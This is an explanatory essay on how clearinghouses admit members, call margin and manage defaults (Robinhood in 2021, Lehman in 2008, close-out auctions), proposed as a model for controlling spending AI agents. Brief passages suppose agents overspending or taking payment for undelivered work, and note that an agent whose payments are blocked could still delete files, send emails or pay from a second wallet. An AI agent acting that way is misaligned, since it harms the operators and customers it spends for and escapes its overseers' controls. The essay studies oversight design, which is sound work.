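# Clearinghouse default management as a model for controlling AI agents through settlement

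## Clearinghouses and AI agent payments: the background

A clearinghouse, or central counterparty (CCP), becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer in a market, and so guarantees both sides. Clearinghouses handle shares, options, futures and many interest rate swaps, which are contracts to exchange fixed interest payments for floating ones. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the G20 governments agreed that standardised derivatives should go through clearinghouses. By February 2013, clearinghouses guaranteed about $158 trillion of interest rate swaps, 41% of the notional amount outstanding.

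A clearinghouse deals directly only with its members, mostly banks and brokers. When a member cannot meet its obligations, the clearinghouse follows a written procedure: it takes the member's collateral, gets rid of the member's trades and shares out any remaining loss. An AI agent is software, today usually built on a large language model, that plans and carries out a task with little supervision. Some agents can now spend money, which creates a problem superficially similar to a member's default. If an agent overspends, buys the wrong thing or takes payment for work it never delivers, somebody has to stop it, and whoever moves the money is well placed to try.

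### One trade through a clearinghouse

Suppose a firm called Alder agrees to buy 100,000 barrels of oil from another called Birch, for delivery in three months at $70 a barrel. If oil rises to $90 and Birch goes bankrupt, Alder must buy its oil elsewhere and pay $2 million more than it planned. Alder bears this risk until Birch delivers the oil.

If both firms are members of a clearinghouse, they submit the trade to it, and the clearinghouse replaces their contract with two new ones. Alder now buys 100,000 barrels from the clearinghouse at $70, and the clearinghouse buys 100,000 barrels from Birch at $70. Lawyers call this replacement novation. Alder and Birch no longer have claims on each other, so neither needs to know whether the other is solvent.

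Suppose a third member, Cedar, has sold Birch 80,000 barrels at the same price, and oil rises to $75. Without a clearinghouse, Birch owes Alder $500,000 and Cedar owes Birch $400,000, so Birch may well need Cedar's money to pay Alder. With a clearinghouse, Birch's sale and purchase have the same counterparty and largely cancel, leaving Birch a net seller of 20,000 barrels that owes $100,000. Cedar owes $400,000, and the clearinghouse passes the combined $500,000 to Alder. This cancelling is called netting, and here it cuts what Birch owes by four fifths. Members settle such gains and losses regularly as prices move, in payments called variation margin.

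The clearinghouse has no stake in the oil price, because it has promised Alder 100,000 barrels while Birch and Cedar have promised it 20,000 and 80,000. It collects from one side whatever it pays out to the other. This is called a matched book, and it is the normal state of a clearinghouse.

Cedar then misses its next payment and fails, having paid everything it owed up to a price of $75. The clearinghouse still owes Alder 100,000 barrels at the old price and has only Birch's 20,000 coming in. It is short 80,000 barrels, so it loses $80,000 for every further dollar the oil price rises. If it needs three days to find another seller and oil reaches $78 by then, it has lost $240,000. It would gain if the price fell, but it never wanted to bet either way. Members post collateral in advance, called initial margin, to cover losses during this interval. The guarantee to Alder holds because the clearinghouse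 has taken on Cedar's side of the trade.

### Clearing, settlement, escrow and guarantee

People often use these words loosely, but the differences matter a good deal for AI agents. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes a market as a chain in which an order becomes a trade, the trade becomes a cleared obligation, and the cleared obligation is settled. Clearing is the work between the trade and the final exchange. It consists of recording who owes what, netting those obligations, collecting collateral and, where there is a clearinghouse, guaranteeing the obligations. Settlement is the exchange itself, in this case of dollars for oil, after which nobody owes anything. The oil trade needs clearing because three months pass between the agreement and the exchange. Buying a coffee with cash needs no clearing because the buyer settles on the spot.

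In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money and releases it only when agreed conditions are met. If the seller never delivers, the buyer gets the money back but no oil. Under a payment guarantee, a bank or similar body promises to pay the seller if the buyer does not, and it may hold no money in the meantime. A clearinghouse promises more than either, since it is a party to both contracts and owes each side full performance. When Cedar fails, an escrow holder would return a deposit and a guarantor would pay money, but the clearinghouse has to find 80,000 barrels.

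### How AI agents pay

Every agent has an operator, the person or firm that runs it and answers for it. Before an agent can pay, it needs permission from its operator or from the customer it serves, in a form that a seller can check. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records this permission in mandates, which are signed digital documents, but does not move the money itself. According to AP2's documentation, an open checkout mandate records the user's limits and goals before the agent has chosen anything, a closed one authorises a particular finished basket, and a separate payment mandate authorises the payment. All of them can later serve as evidence in a dispute. Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, and version 0.2 covers purchases made while no human is present.

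Mastercard ties permission more closely to the payment. Its Agent Pay for Machines, introduced in June 2026, lets a business issue credentials to its agents and set permitted purchases and spending limits, which Mastercard's system enforces at the point of payment, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments*. The product was still a pilot in October 2026, as The Block reported in *Mastercard opens early access to AI agent payments* (2026). OpenAI and Stripe's protocol instead lets a user complete a purchase inside a conversation with an AI assistant, but OpenAI has withdrawn its instant checkout pilot, according to Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026).

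The money then travels over a rail, a system that carries payments. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* distinguishes purchases on a person's behalf, such as a flight, from payments between pieces of software, such as a fraction of a dollar for a single database query. Cards work for the flight but not for the query, because the minimum card fee, which OpenZeppelin (2026) estimates at about $0.30, could exceed the payment itself. Small payments therefore tend to use stablecoins, which are blockchain tokens whose issuers aim to keep each one worth a dollar.

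The most widely used protocol for such payments is x402, which came out of the crypto exchange Coinbase and takes its name from an old web status code, "402 Payment Required". A purchase runs like this:

1. The agent requests something from a server, for example a page of market data.
2. The server returns a 402 response with a price.
3. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer that amount and repeats its request.
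4. An intermediary called a facilitator checks the signature, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network fee.

The stablecoins go directly from the buyer's wallet to the seller's. USDC, the stablecoin issued by Circle, makes up 99.6% of the money by value, according to *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain analytics firm TRM Labs. A demonstration described at the Clifford Chance roundtable combined AP2 with x402 in one purchase, so the permission system and the payment rail can come from different makers.

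An x402 payment normally leaves almost nothing to clear, because the money arrives at about the same time as the goods. Exceptions include Mastercard's pilot, in which an agent spent a marketing agency's budget in nine payments to two suppliers. Sellers on that system can collect signed vouchers and redeem them later in a batch. Until then the seller is giving credit, if only briefly, and clearing begins with delays of this kind.

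Escrow is the least developed part of AI agent payments. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, would have a client lock up the budget for a job and let only a designated evaluator mark the job complete. The Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and the payments blockchain Tempo, can hold a sum in escrow and meter the agent's usage against it, according to Dune's *Agentic payments*. The busiest escrow with public figures is a shop checkout built on a Coinbase contract. In August 2026 it handled roughly 169,000 payments worth about $7 million, with 70 refunds, according to Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026). The average payment was about $41, which looks more like people shopping than agents buying data.

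### How much agents spend

Anyone can read the blockchains that x402 runs on, so public counts of its transactions exist. One of the latest, by the analytics firm Chainalysis, is reported in *Coinbase's x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026). *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful, an academic study of 280 days of payments on Base, the Coinbase blockchain that carries much of the traffic.

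| Source | Period | What it covers | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | x402, less identified wash and test activity | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
| OpenZeppelin, citing Keyrock | May 2025 to April 2026 | Agent payments on blockchains generally | 176 million | $73 million |
| Ling and colleagues | 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | x402 on Base | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
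| Hodge | From May 2025, published 9 September 2026 | x402 on Base, Solana and Polygon | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Ishtiaque, citing Chainalysis | To the end of September 2026 | x402 on Base | 138.5 million | not given |
| Bitquery | August 2026 alone | Every transfer of the same technical type on five blockchains | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion |

These figures are poor evidence of what AI agents buy. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other authorised USDC transfer. Anyone counting x402 payments therefore has to decide which transfers to include, and that choice can change the total greatly. About 88% of Bitquery's $2.59 billion went through one contract that moves USDC between blockchains and has nothing to do with agents.

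The number of payments is also easy to inflate, because the facilitator covers the network fee and a firm can send its own money in circles almost for free. Ling and colleagues put the fees for all 136.7 million payments in their sample at about $355,583. By tracing which wallets had funded which others, they found that 21.2% of the payments went from a wallet to itself or around a closed loop, and a further 63.8% stayed within a cluster of linked wallets. The payments within clusters are not necessarily fake, since a platform that manages wallets for its customers' agents would produce the same pattern, but they are not evidence of independent trade either. Their estimate of genuine spending ranges from $187,861, which they could trace to a service in x402's public catalogue, to $20.3 million, which they could not show to be manufactured.

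Hodge tried to identify the payments made by agents. He first removed self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million since May 2025. Under a loose test, which counted any wallet making small payments of varying size as an agent, agents accounted for 7.5% of that, or about $1.9 million. Under a strict test, which also required months of activity and either an entry in a public agent registry or more than one seller, they accounted for 0.6%, or about $150,000. Hodge concedes that he may be undercounting, since an agent that does one job and always pays one price would look like an ordinary script.

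The trend is also unclear. Monthly x402 volume fell from $5.15 million in November 2025 to $1.19 million in May 2026, according to CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*. Participants in the Clifford Chance roundtable wondered whether rewards, rather than demand, had produced the early numbers. On the card side, Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, told investors that volumes were rising week on week but were not yet significant, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* (2026).

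The sums at stake are small, and the short record of AI agents may be a bigger handicap for anyone hoping to copy a clearinghouse. A clearinghouse can use long price histories to work out how much collateral to demand, but nobody has a comparable history of agents that took a job or a budget and failed.

### Four meanings of "stopping"

Stopping a failing member can mean four things, and Cedar's failure involves all of them. The clearinghouse can refuse new business, so that Cedar can't add to the 80,000 barrels it already owes. It can freeze money, holding Cedar's collateral and anything it would otherwise have paid Cedar. It can remove the open position by finding another firm to take over the 80,000 barrels or by buying them in the market. And it can make someone pay the $240,000, beginning with Cedar.

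None of these steps accomplishes the others. A refusal leaves the old contract in place, with its losses still growing. A freeze keeps Cedar's collateral from leaving but does not produce any oil. Once the clearinghouse has replaced the 80,000 barrels, the loss stops growing, but somebody still has to bear it. Taking $240,000 from Cedar would not replace the barrels.

The clearinghouse controls its own books and the collateral it holds, because Cedar accepted its rules on joining. It does not touch Cedar's software, so Cedar's trading programs can keep sending orders all night, and the clearinghouse will reject them. It also cannot stop Cedar from trading elsewhere. Its control is enough because the danger to the other members comes from Cedar's contracts, which are on the clearinghouse's books. With an AI agent, some of the danger may come from actions other than the payments being controlled.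 If someone blocks an agent's payments, it can still delete files or send emails, and it can still pay if it has a second wallet.

A settlement layer is a system that holds and moves the money for a transaction and can refuse, delay or reverse the movement. It could do some of the four things to an agent more easily than others. Mastercard's spending limits can already refuse payments, and escrow can hold money back. Plain x402 offers much less. Hodge notes that it has no step at which anyone could hold a payment for review. A facilitator could presumably decline to submit a payment, but Ling and colleagues counted 30 facilitators in a system that anyone may join, so another might accept it. Removing open positions is harder to picture, because a half-finished research job, unlike a barrel of oil, may have no market price. It is also unclear who should be made to pay. Visa lists the person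 who gave the instruction, the platform that ran the agent, the company that built the model and the merchant, and finds no obvious answer among them. One suggestion at the Clifford Chance roundtable was to require insurance and a stake for higher-value transactions, as existing clearing systems do. Whether that would work for agents depends on how a clearinghouse does each of the four things to a member, and on what it must already have in hand before the member fails.

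## Admitting members and calling margin

A clearinghouse needs to hold a member's money before the member defaults. It therefore decides who may join, keeps checking that members can pay, and collects margin from them every business day. Most members never default, so these routines are the only controls they face.

### Who may join

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates the clearinghouses for US shares. Its rule, *Standards for clearing agencies* (eCFR, text as of August 2026), requires a clearinghouse to publish entry criteria that are objective and reflect risk. Members must have enough money to meet their obligations and systems that can handle the work, and the clearinghouse must keep checking that they do.

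The rule also limits how selective a clearinghouse can be. A firm with net capital of at least $50 million must be able to join if it meets the other reasonable standards. (Net capital is roughly what a broker would have left if it sold its liquid assets and paid its debts.) A clearinghouse that wants a higher minimum has to convince the SEC that it could not control the risk in other ways. It cannot require a minimum volume of trading. Without these limits, existing members could use the entry standards to keep out competitors.

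A firm with $50 million can still build up positions that would bankrupt it in a week, so checks continue after it joins. The National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC), which clears US share trades, gives its members credit ratings that take into account capital, earnings, liquidity and management quality. Firms with the weakest ratings go on a Watch List, according to a June 2022 report by the staff of the House Financial Services Committee. NSCC can then demand larger deposits or more frequent financial reports from them, and can visit their offices. It placed a smaller group under "enhanced surveillance" without telling them, and the Committee's staff thought this missed a chance to get those firms to change their conduct.

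A clearinghouse can also restrain a member that takes on too much risk. It may cap the size of a position or charge more as the position grows. NSCC, for example, adds margin for holdings that would be expensive to sell quickly. It also charges an "excess capital premium" when a member's margin requirement exceeds its spare capital. Bodson (2021), then chief executive of NSCC's parent company, DTCC, told Congress that NSCC adopted the premium in 2006, after a member's failure had disrupted the market. To avoid the premium, a member can choose to raise capital or cut risk, which may mean restricting its own clients, as Finadium explains.

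### Variation margin

Under the SEC's rule, a clearinghouse must at least once a day revalue every position and collect variation margin, such as Cedar's $400,000 in the oil example.

Frequent payment keeps a loss from building up unnoticed. A member that cannot pay for Tuesday's price move misses the payment on Tuesday or Wednesday, while the sum is still small. But the clearinghouse owes the same money to the members whose positions gained, so it can't give a late payer much time.

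### Initial margin

Initial margin has to cover price moves after a member stops paying, as Cedar did. The SEC's rule requires enough margin to cover, with at least 99% confidence, the loss that could arise between the last margin payment and the end of the close-out. The Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures, international standards from 2012, use the same percentage.

In its simplest form the calculation is:

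initial margin = V × σ × √h × z

Here V is the value of the position, σ is the standard deviation of its daily price changes (its volatility), and h is the number of days needed to close it out. z is the number of standard deviations that covers the chosen share of outcomes, which is 2.33 for 99% of a normal distribution.

Take a position worth $50 million with a daily volatility of 2% and a close-out period of two days:

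1. One standard deviation over one day is 2% of $50 million, or $1 million.
2. Over two days it is $1 million × √2, or about $1.41 million. The multiplier is less than two because a gain on one day often offsets a loss on the other.
3. Multiplying by 2.33 gives about $3.3 million.

If the member defaults, there is a 1% chance that closing out the position will cost more than $3.3 million. Under the same distribution, the average loss in those cases is about $3.8 million, so the margin would fall short by an average of around half a million dollars. Cedar's position was worth $6 million when it stopped paying. With 2% volatility and three days to close out, the formula gives a margin of about $480,000, twice the $240,000 that the clearinghouse lost.

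The percentage and the number of days are policy choices that greatly affect the margin required. The European Union's 2013 standards for clearinghouses set 99.5% and five days for derivatives traded outside an exchange. Under those standards, the $50 million position would need about $5.8 million.

Extreme events happen more often in real markets than the normal distribution predicts. A large holding may also take longer to sell than the model assumes, and the volatility figure comes from past prices. At Nasdaq Clearing in 2018, one trader's margin fell far short of his loss. Clearinghouses therefore backtest their models by comparing the margin they collected with the losses that later occurred. The SEC's rule requires a backtest every day, a closer review every month and an independent validation every year. A sound 99% model should fail on two or three of the roughly 250 trading days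 in a year, but a 98% model might fail on only five, so one year of data is barely enough to tell them apart.

A clearinghouse also needs accurate records of what each member holds, because gains on one position can offset losses on another. Robinhood, a US broker popular with small investors, nearly failed to supply such records on 25 January 2021. It had to send the Options Clearing Corporation, the clearinghouse for US share options, a file showing which of its customers' positions offset each other. Without the file, the clearinghouse would have calculated margin as if none of them did, and Robinhood's staff estimated a charge of $1.6 to $1.9 billion. Robinhood sent the file one minute before an extended deadline, and the actual charge was $92 million.

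Members post initial margin in cash or in other assets that the clearinghouse can easily sell. The SEC's rule requires the clearinghouse to apply a cautious discount, called a haircut, to the value of those assets. With a 5% haircut, a $100 bond counts as $95 of margin.

### Calls during the day

NSCC's single daily requirement combines a volatility charge, its form of initial margin, with a charge for price changes and several smaller charges. Members usually have until 10:00 a.m. to pay any shortfall. Since the SEC amended its rule in October 2024, clearinghouses have also had to watch their exposures throughout the day. They must be able to call for more margin whenever a member crosses a risk threshold or markets become volatile, and must keep a record when they decide against a call.

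NSCC takes a snapshot of every member's portfolio every 15 minutes, generally from 10:00 a.m. to 4:30 p.m., according to its filing, which the SEC published as *Proposed Rule Change Concerning the Collection of Intraday Margin* (2025). NSCC may call for money if price moves since the last valuation equal at least 80% of the member's volatility charge that morning, or if new trades have at least doubled that charge and the increase exceeds $250,000.

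Crossing a threshold starts a review, in which staff decide whether to call for margin. They may hold off if the member's later trades will cancel its earlier ones, or if someone entered a trade by mistake. Many crypto markets instead close the position automatically, with no call or review. The filing also proposed letting NSCC lower the thresholds for a single member in difficulty, and requiring staff to document every charge they waived. NSCC planned to introduce the changes by 15 December 2025.

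### Why calls grow when cash is scarce

If the volatility of the $50 million position doubles to 4% a day and the rest of the formula stays the same, the margin doubles to $6.6 million and the member must post another $3.3 million at once. It probably also owes variation margin, since a 4% fall in price costs the holder $2 million.

Other members with similar positions get similar calls on the same morning. Banks become more cautious about lending, and members short of cash sell whatever they can. Those sales push prices down and volatility up, which raises the next day's margin. Economists call such margin procyclical because it amplifies market swings. Regulators took up the problem after the "dash for cash" of March 2020, according to IOSCO (2025), the international body of securities regulators.

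Procyclicality is hard to remove, because margin has to reflect risk in order to protect anyone. A clearinghouse that ignored a doubling of volatility would be holding half the collateral it needed just when a default was most likely. Regulators therefore try to make members pay more in calm markets, so that they have less to find in a crisis. Under the EU's 2013 standards a clearinghouse has to use at least one of three dampers:

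- It can add a buffer of at least 25% to its margin and let members use it up when requirements rise sharply. In the example the member would post $4.1 million in calm markets and need another $2.5 million, instead of $3.3 million, when volatility doubled.
- It can give at least a 25% weight to periods of past stress when it estimates volatility, so that the estimate never forgets a crisis.
- It can keep margin from falling below the level implied by ten years of price history. If volatility over those years averaged 3%, the member would post $4.9 million in calm markets, and the extra call would be about $1.65 million.

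All three tie up money that members could use elsewhere, and none of them removes the extra call. The margin section of the SEC's rule contains no such list. It requires clearinghouses to review their models more often in volatile markets, which may make margin more accurate without making it steadier.

The latest international work focuses on helping members anticipate margin calls. BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO's *Transparency and responsiveness of initial margin in centrally cleared markets* (2025), by three international committees of bank supervisors, central banks and securities regulators, sets out ten proposals. According to Finadium's *Global standard-setting bodies publish three final reports on margin*, they are meant to help members and regulators understand how margin requirements arise and how quickly they could change. As of January 2025, the committees had not yet decided how to implement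 them. Better forecasts would help a member arrange credit in advance but would not reduce the margin it owed.

### NSCC's demand on Robinhood

Robinhood is an example of a member that did not see a margin call coming. In late January 2021 small investors, many of them Robinhood customers, were buying shares in GameStop, a struggling chain of video game shops, and in the cinema company AMC. Buyers and sellers then had two days to exchange money and stock (Congressional Research Service, 2021), and NSCC guaranteed every purchase during that time. If Robinhood had failed, NSCC would have had to take over its customers' unsettled purchases at the agreed prices and sell the shares for whatever price it could get.

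The Committee's report gives Robinhood's requirement at NSCC over this period:

| Date | Margin required |
|---|---|
| 10 June 2020 (highest of the year) | $300 million |
| 31 December 2020 | $73 million |
| 27 January 2021, end of day | $693 million |
| 28 January, 5:11 a.m. | $3.7 billion |
| 28 January, 9:11 a.m. | $1.4 billion |
| 29 January, start of day | $354 million |
| 1 February, start of day | $753 million |

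On 27 January, Robinhood paid $411 million to meet a margin call during the day. An automated notice at 5:11 the next morning required about $3 billion more by 10:00. The total requirement included a $1.3 billion volatility charge, roughly $1.1 billion of which came from AMC and GameStop, and a $2.2 billion excess capital premium.

Robinhood had not planned for the premium. NSCC had published the formula, but Robinhood's spreadsheet covered only the volatility charge, and the night before, its head of data science had called NSCC's charges a "black box". A stress test earlier that month had doubled the 31 December figure of $73 million. At 6:29 a.m. the head of Robinhood's clearing business texted a colleague about a "huge liquidity issue".

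Robinhood's cash that morning peaked at about $1.44 billion, so it could not have paid. Without relief, it would have defaulted at 10:00, and NSCC could have refused to clear its trades and sold off its portfolio. Robinhood's chief legal officer called a lawyer he knew at DTCC to ask for relief. NSCC first offered to cut the premium to about $876 million, using a method it had applied before. At 9:11, 19 minutes before the market opened, NSCC cut the premium to zero. Robinhood then wired the remaining $734 million.

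By then Robinhood had decided to stop its customers from buying 13 stocks, including GameStop and AMC, while still letting them sell. The ban began between 6:30 and 7:30 that morning. Purchases increase a broker's unsettled position and sales reduce it, so the ban was a way to lower the next morning's requirement. GameStop closed 44.3% lower that day, according to a memorandum by the House Financial Services Committee. On 29 January Robinhood replaced the ban with limits of one to five shares per customer on 50 stocks. It lifted the last limits, on GameStop and AMC, on the evening of 4 February, after raising more than $3 billion from investors.

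The requirement fell to $354 million the day after the ban, and the Committee's staff thought the ban was the likely reason. Some of the fall would have happened anyway, since trades from 26 January had settled by then. Still, Robinhood's executives told the Committee they had designed the limits to reduce their margin, which is good evidence that a margin call restrained trading without any default. SEC staff reached a similar view in their *Staff Report on Equity and Options Market Structure Conditions in Early 2021* (2021). In a passage quoted by The Trade, they wrote that the clearinghouses' controls "effectively led others in the transaction chain" to pause.

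The restraint also reached nonmember firms. Apex, a broker that cleared trades for hundreds of smaller ones, got a large demand from NSCC that morning. It told those brokers to stop accepting purchases of GameStop, AMC and the headphone maker Koss, and nearly all of them complied until Apex lifted the restriction that afternoon. Margin does not explain every restriction that day. Interactive Brokers, which had plenty of capital, barred purchases of 22 stocks and said it was protecting itself and its customers from an unstable market.

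NSCC's control was effective but rather crude. NSCC set the margin for Robinhood's risk, and Robinhood decided who would bear the consequences. Customers who had done nothing wrong could sell but not buy as the share price fell. The excess capital premium was also highly procyclical, more than doubling Robinhood's requirement on a morning when the underlying charges had already jumped. SEC staff suggested that a shorter settlement period might reduce such risks, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC GameStop report backs Gensler push to toughen rules*. The US moved to one-day settlement in May 2024, which leaves fewer unsettled trades for NSCC to guarantee at any moment.

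The waiver is harder to justify. NSCC waived the premium for all six members that had incurred it that morning, on the grounds that collecting it could have endangered the wider market. *Games of hazard*, a Risk.net commentary, objected that NSCC's rulebook let it revise the charge in "unusual circumstances" that it defined for itself. The objection has some force, because this was not an isolated case. MLex's *US stock clearinghouse’s broader failures exposed by GameStop volatility probe* reports that eight firms received waivers between January 2019 and February 2021. The Committee's staff found that NSCC was more likely to waive the premium when the total charged was higher, and NSCC told them that some brokers knowingly stayed short of capital and risked paying it. However, enforcing the premium on 28 January would have put a broker with millions of customers into default over a charge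 that NSCC's staff considered inappropriate that day.

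## Declaring a default and closing out positions

NSCC's waiver spared Robinhood a default. A member that misses a payment and gets no waiver loses control of its positions, and the clearinghouse has to dispose of them before losses use up the member's collateral. Until the positions are gone, the clearinghouse bears their risk itself, as it did with Cedar's 80,000 barrels.

### Declaring the default

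A missed margin payment is the clearest ground for declaring a default, but a clearinghouse can declare one before any payment is missed. On 15 September 2008, the US investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. Early that morning it had met its margin calls at the Paris arm of LCH.Clearnet, the clearinghouse group now called LCH, but LCH's staff in London concluded that it would probably not pay there. They declared two Lehman companies in default at 9:15, according to de Terán (2008), who reconstructed the episode for Financial News from interviews with LCH's managers. LCH.Clearnet (2008) sent one of the companies, Lehman Brothers Special Financing, a one-paragraph notice signed by the chief executive, Roger Liddell. The notice cites Rule 3 of LCH's Default Rules and gives no reason.

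CME Group, which runs futures exchanges in Chicago and New York and clears their trades, went further. It used a rule for financial emergencies to act against Lehman's US broker, a member that was not behind on any margin requirement. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010), an inquiry for the bankruptcy court, reprints the rule in full. The rule applies when the president of the exchange or of its clearing house decides that the condition of a member or one of its affiliates endangers the exchange or the wider market. A panel of senior officials can then act even if the member still satisfies every financial requirement. By unanimous vote, the panel can limit the member's positions, demand more collateral, suspend the member, or order the sale or transfer of everything it holds. The member can ask for a hearing before the board.

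So the written rules specify who decides, how they vote and what they can order, but leave the timing to judgment. A fixed trigger would be more predictable for members, but it would have made LCH wait, in volatile markets, for a missed payment that its staff already expected. Declaring a default early can cause a firm to fail when it might have survived. CME thought this was unlikely with Lehman. Timothy Doar, who managed risk at its clearing house, told Valukas that even a large increase in cash would not have kept the broker going as a member for long.

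CPMI-IOSCO's *Central counterparty default management auctions* (2020) describes how clearinghouses assign the decisions that follow a declaration. The board stays responsible for the whole procedure. It may let risk managers decide how to package positions for sale, but keep any decision that would use the default fund, which members pay into to cover losses beyond the defaulter's own resources. Clearinghouses can also name stand-ins so that an executive's absence does not delay a hedge.

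### Cutting off trades and taking over the account

A failing member trades like any other until the clearinghouse declares it in default. In Davies' *LCH SwapClear and Lehman's*, people who ran SwapClear, LCH's service for clearing interest rate swaps, recall that other firms hurried trades into clearing during Lehman's last week. SwapClear kept accepting trades and calling margin up to the last moment.

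At 9:15 LCH cut off access to trading for Lehman and its customers and shut down Lehman's payment systems, none of which depended on anyone at Lehman obeying. CME put Lehman's broker on "liquidation only" status, which allowed it to reduce its positions but not add to them, and told Lehman's staff to try to sell. Over the next two days the broker slightly added to its positions, which Doar attributed to confusion and chaos at the firm.

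Declaring the default also made LCH responsible for all of Lehman's positions, including those of its clients, and LCH had to find out quickly which belonged to clients. Its risk staff had spent the weekend planning hedges. The week before, they had checked phone numbers for everyone from Lehman's head of futures to officials at its payment bank. On Monday, Lehman's traders did not answer their phones, and LCH could not get into Lehman's offices. Liddell met the administrators, PwC, that afternoon, but by night LCH had only reams of coded printouts, because someone had blocked the computer ports in Lehman's offices. Usable data came on Tuesday afternoon from Lehman's New York broker, which was still operating. LCH had lost about 36 hours, and the data confirmed that Lehman had mixed client positions with its own.

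### Hedging

A clearinghouse that cannot yet close out a position can still reduce its risk with a hedge, a second trade that gains when the first one loses. Suppose that on the day Cedar fails nobody will sell 80,000 barrels of the right grade, so the clearinghouse buys futures on a similar oil. Over the next three days Cedar's grade rises by $3 and the similar one by $2.70. The clearinghouse loses $240,000 on the barrels it still has to buy and makes $216,000 on the futures, a net loss of $24,000. Traders call the risk of such a mismatch basis risk.

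CPMI-IOSCO regards the period straight after the declaration as generally the best time to hedge, though a clearinghouse may wait until it knows which client positions are leaving. It can hedge only the large risks that trade easily, such as a general rise in interest rates, and leave the rest to whoever buys the portfolio. A hedged portfolio should attract more and better bids, because the buyer takes on less risk. In a thin market, however, hedging can cost more than going straight to an auction. Asking many dealers for prices may also reveal that a member has failed.

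### Moving clients to another member

A defaulter's clients may be solvent and still need their positions, often to protect against another risk. Porting moves the positions and their collateral to another member, if one will accept them.

LCH began transferring Lehman's clients in earnest on the Wednesday. Its risk group had to approve each move, because LCH held collateral against the net position in the account. If one client has bought 100 contracts and another has sold 90, together they need collateral for only ten. If the first client leaves, the account is short 90 contracts with collateral for ten, so the clearinghouse may have to move both clients together. LCH scheduled some transfers this way. By the time LCH announced a 90% cut in its exposure to Lehman, it had completed the vast majority of client requests, according to Global Custodian's *LCH.Clearnet Greatly Lowers Lehman Risk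 Exposure*.

LCH could wait because it cleared many kinds of product and had spare margin in some markets while it sorted out others. Liddell doubted that a less diversified clearinghouse would have had the time. It would have had to close everything in the house account, leaving many clients unhedged.

### Selling, and designing an auction

A clearinghouse can sell heavily traded exchange contracts in the market. It can also negotiate with a single buyer. An auction suits portfolios that are too large or too unusual for either method, but it requires more work from the other members, who must value the portfolio at short notice. LCH considered selling Lehman's exchange-traded positions in the market, either directly or by paying a dealer. It chose auctions because Liddell thought they would disturb prices least and knew that many firms were interested. Bidders signed non-disclosure agreements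 and then had a few hours to study the portfolios.

According to CPMI-IOSCO, a clearinghouse may split a portfolio by currency, maturity or product type so that firms with limited capital can bid for part of it. If offsetting positions go to different buyers, each buyer takes on an unhedged position and will charge for the risk, so hedges normally go into the same package as the positions they protect.

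The format also affects the price. Suppose the clearinghouse auctions Cedar's obligation when oil stands at $78. Cedar had paid its losses up to $75, so a fair payment for taking over the obligation is $3 a barrel, or $240,000. In a "single unit pay your price" auction, every firm bids for the whole position and the best bid wins. If a firm called Dogwood wins by offering to take over the obligation for $3.30 a barrel, the clearinghouse pays it $264,000. Clearinghouses commonly use this format for interest rate swaps, because they have usually hedged most of the risk beforehand.

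In a "modified Dutch" auction, firms bid for parts of the portfolio. Say Dogwood offers to take 40,000 barrels at $3.10, Elm 30,000 at $3.20 and Fir 30,000 at $3.50. The clearinghouse accepts the cheapest offers until it has placed all 80,000 barrels, so it needs only 10,000 from Fir. It then pays every winner the last accepted price, $3.50, for a total of $280,000. That is $16,000 more than Dogwood's bid for the whole, but this auction can place the portfolio even if no firm can take all 80,000 barrels. Clearinghouses tend to use it when a lot of risk remains in the portfolio.

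Some clearinghouses also set a reserve price and reject any bid worse than it. This may limit the loss, but the models used to set the reserve can lag the market, causing the clearinghouse to reject reasonable offers. If bidders know the reserve, they may have little reason to offer anything better.

### Getting members to bid

Some clearinghouses require members to bid, and fine or discipline those that do not. The size of the required bid may be proportional to a member's activity in the product. CPMI-IOSCO suggests that the required bids add up to more than the whole portfolio, in case some members fail to bid.

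A member can meet such an obligation with a bid so poor that it is bound to lose. Clearinghouses usually discourage this through juniorisation, which uses poor bidders' default fund contributions before anyone else's. Suppose ten members have each paid $10 million into the fund, and the auction leaves it with a loss of $30 million. If they shared the loss equally, each would lose $3 million. With juniorisation, the three worst bidders lose their $10 million each and the other seven lose nothing. This deterrent is weak if members expect the defaulter's collateral to cover the whole loss or expect the loss to consume the entire fund.

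Clearinghouses may also let members' clients bid, since some hedge funds and trading firms can price a portfolio as well as a bank can. But clients pay nothing into the default fund, so they lose little by bidding poorly, and some may take part just to see the defaulter's positions. Members also have to guarantee their clients' bids. Clearinghouses therefore tend to admit only large, sophisticated clients and may require the member's consent.

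### Borrowed traders, leaks and drills

A clearinghouse employs risk managers but usually not active traders, so after a default it may call in a default management group, typically three to five traders on loan from members. They recommend hedges and ways of splitting the defaulter's portfolio. Their employers may bid on the same portfolio a few days later, so the clearinghouse needs rules on confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

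A leak can be expensive, because dealers who learn that a clearinghouse has to buy 80,000 barrels can buy first and sell to it at a higher price. Non-disclosure agreements and releasing details in stages give it some protection. It can also ask for two-way prices, where each firm quotes for both buying and selling the portfolio and learns the true direction only after the auction. But two-way quotes take longer to prepare, and every extra bidder is another possible source of a leak.

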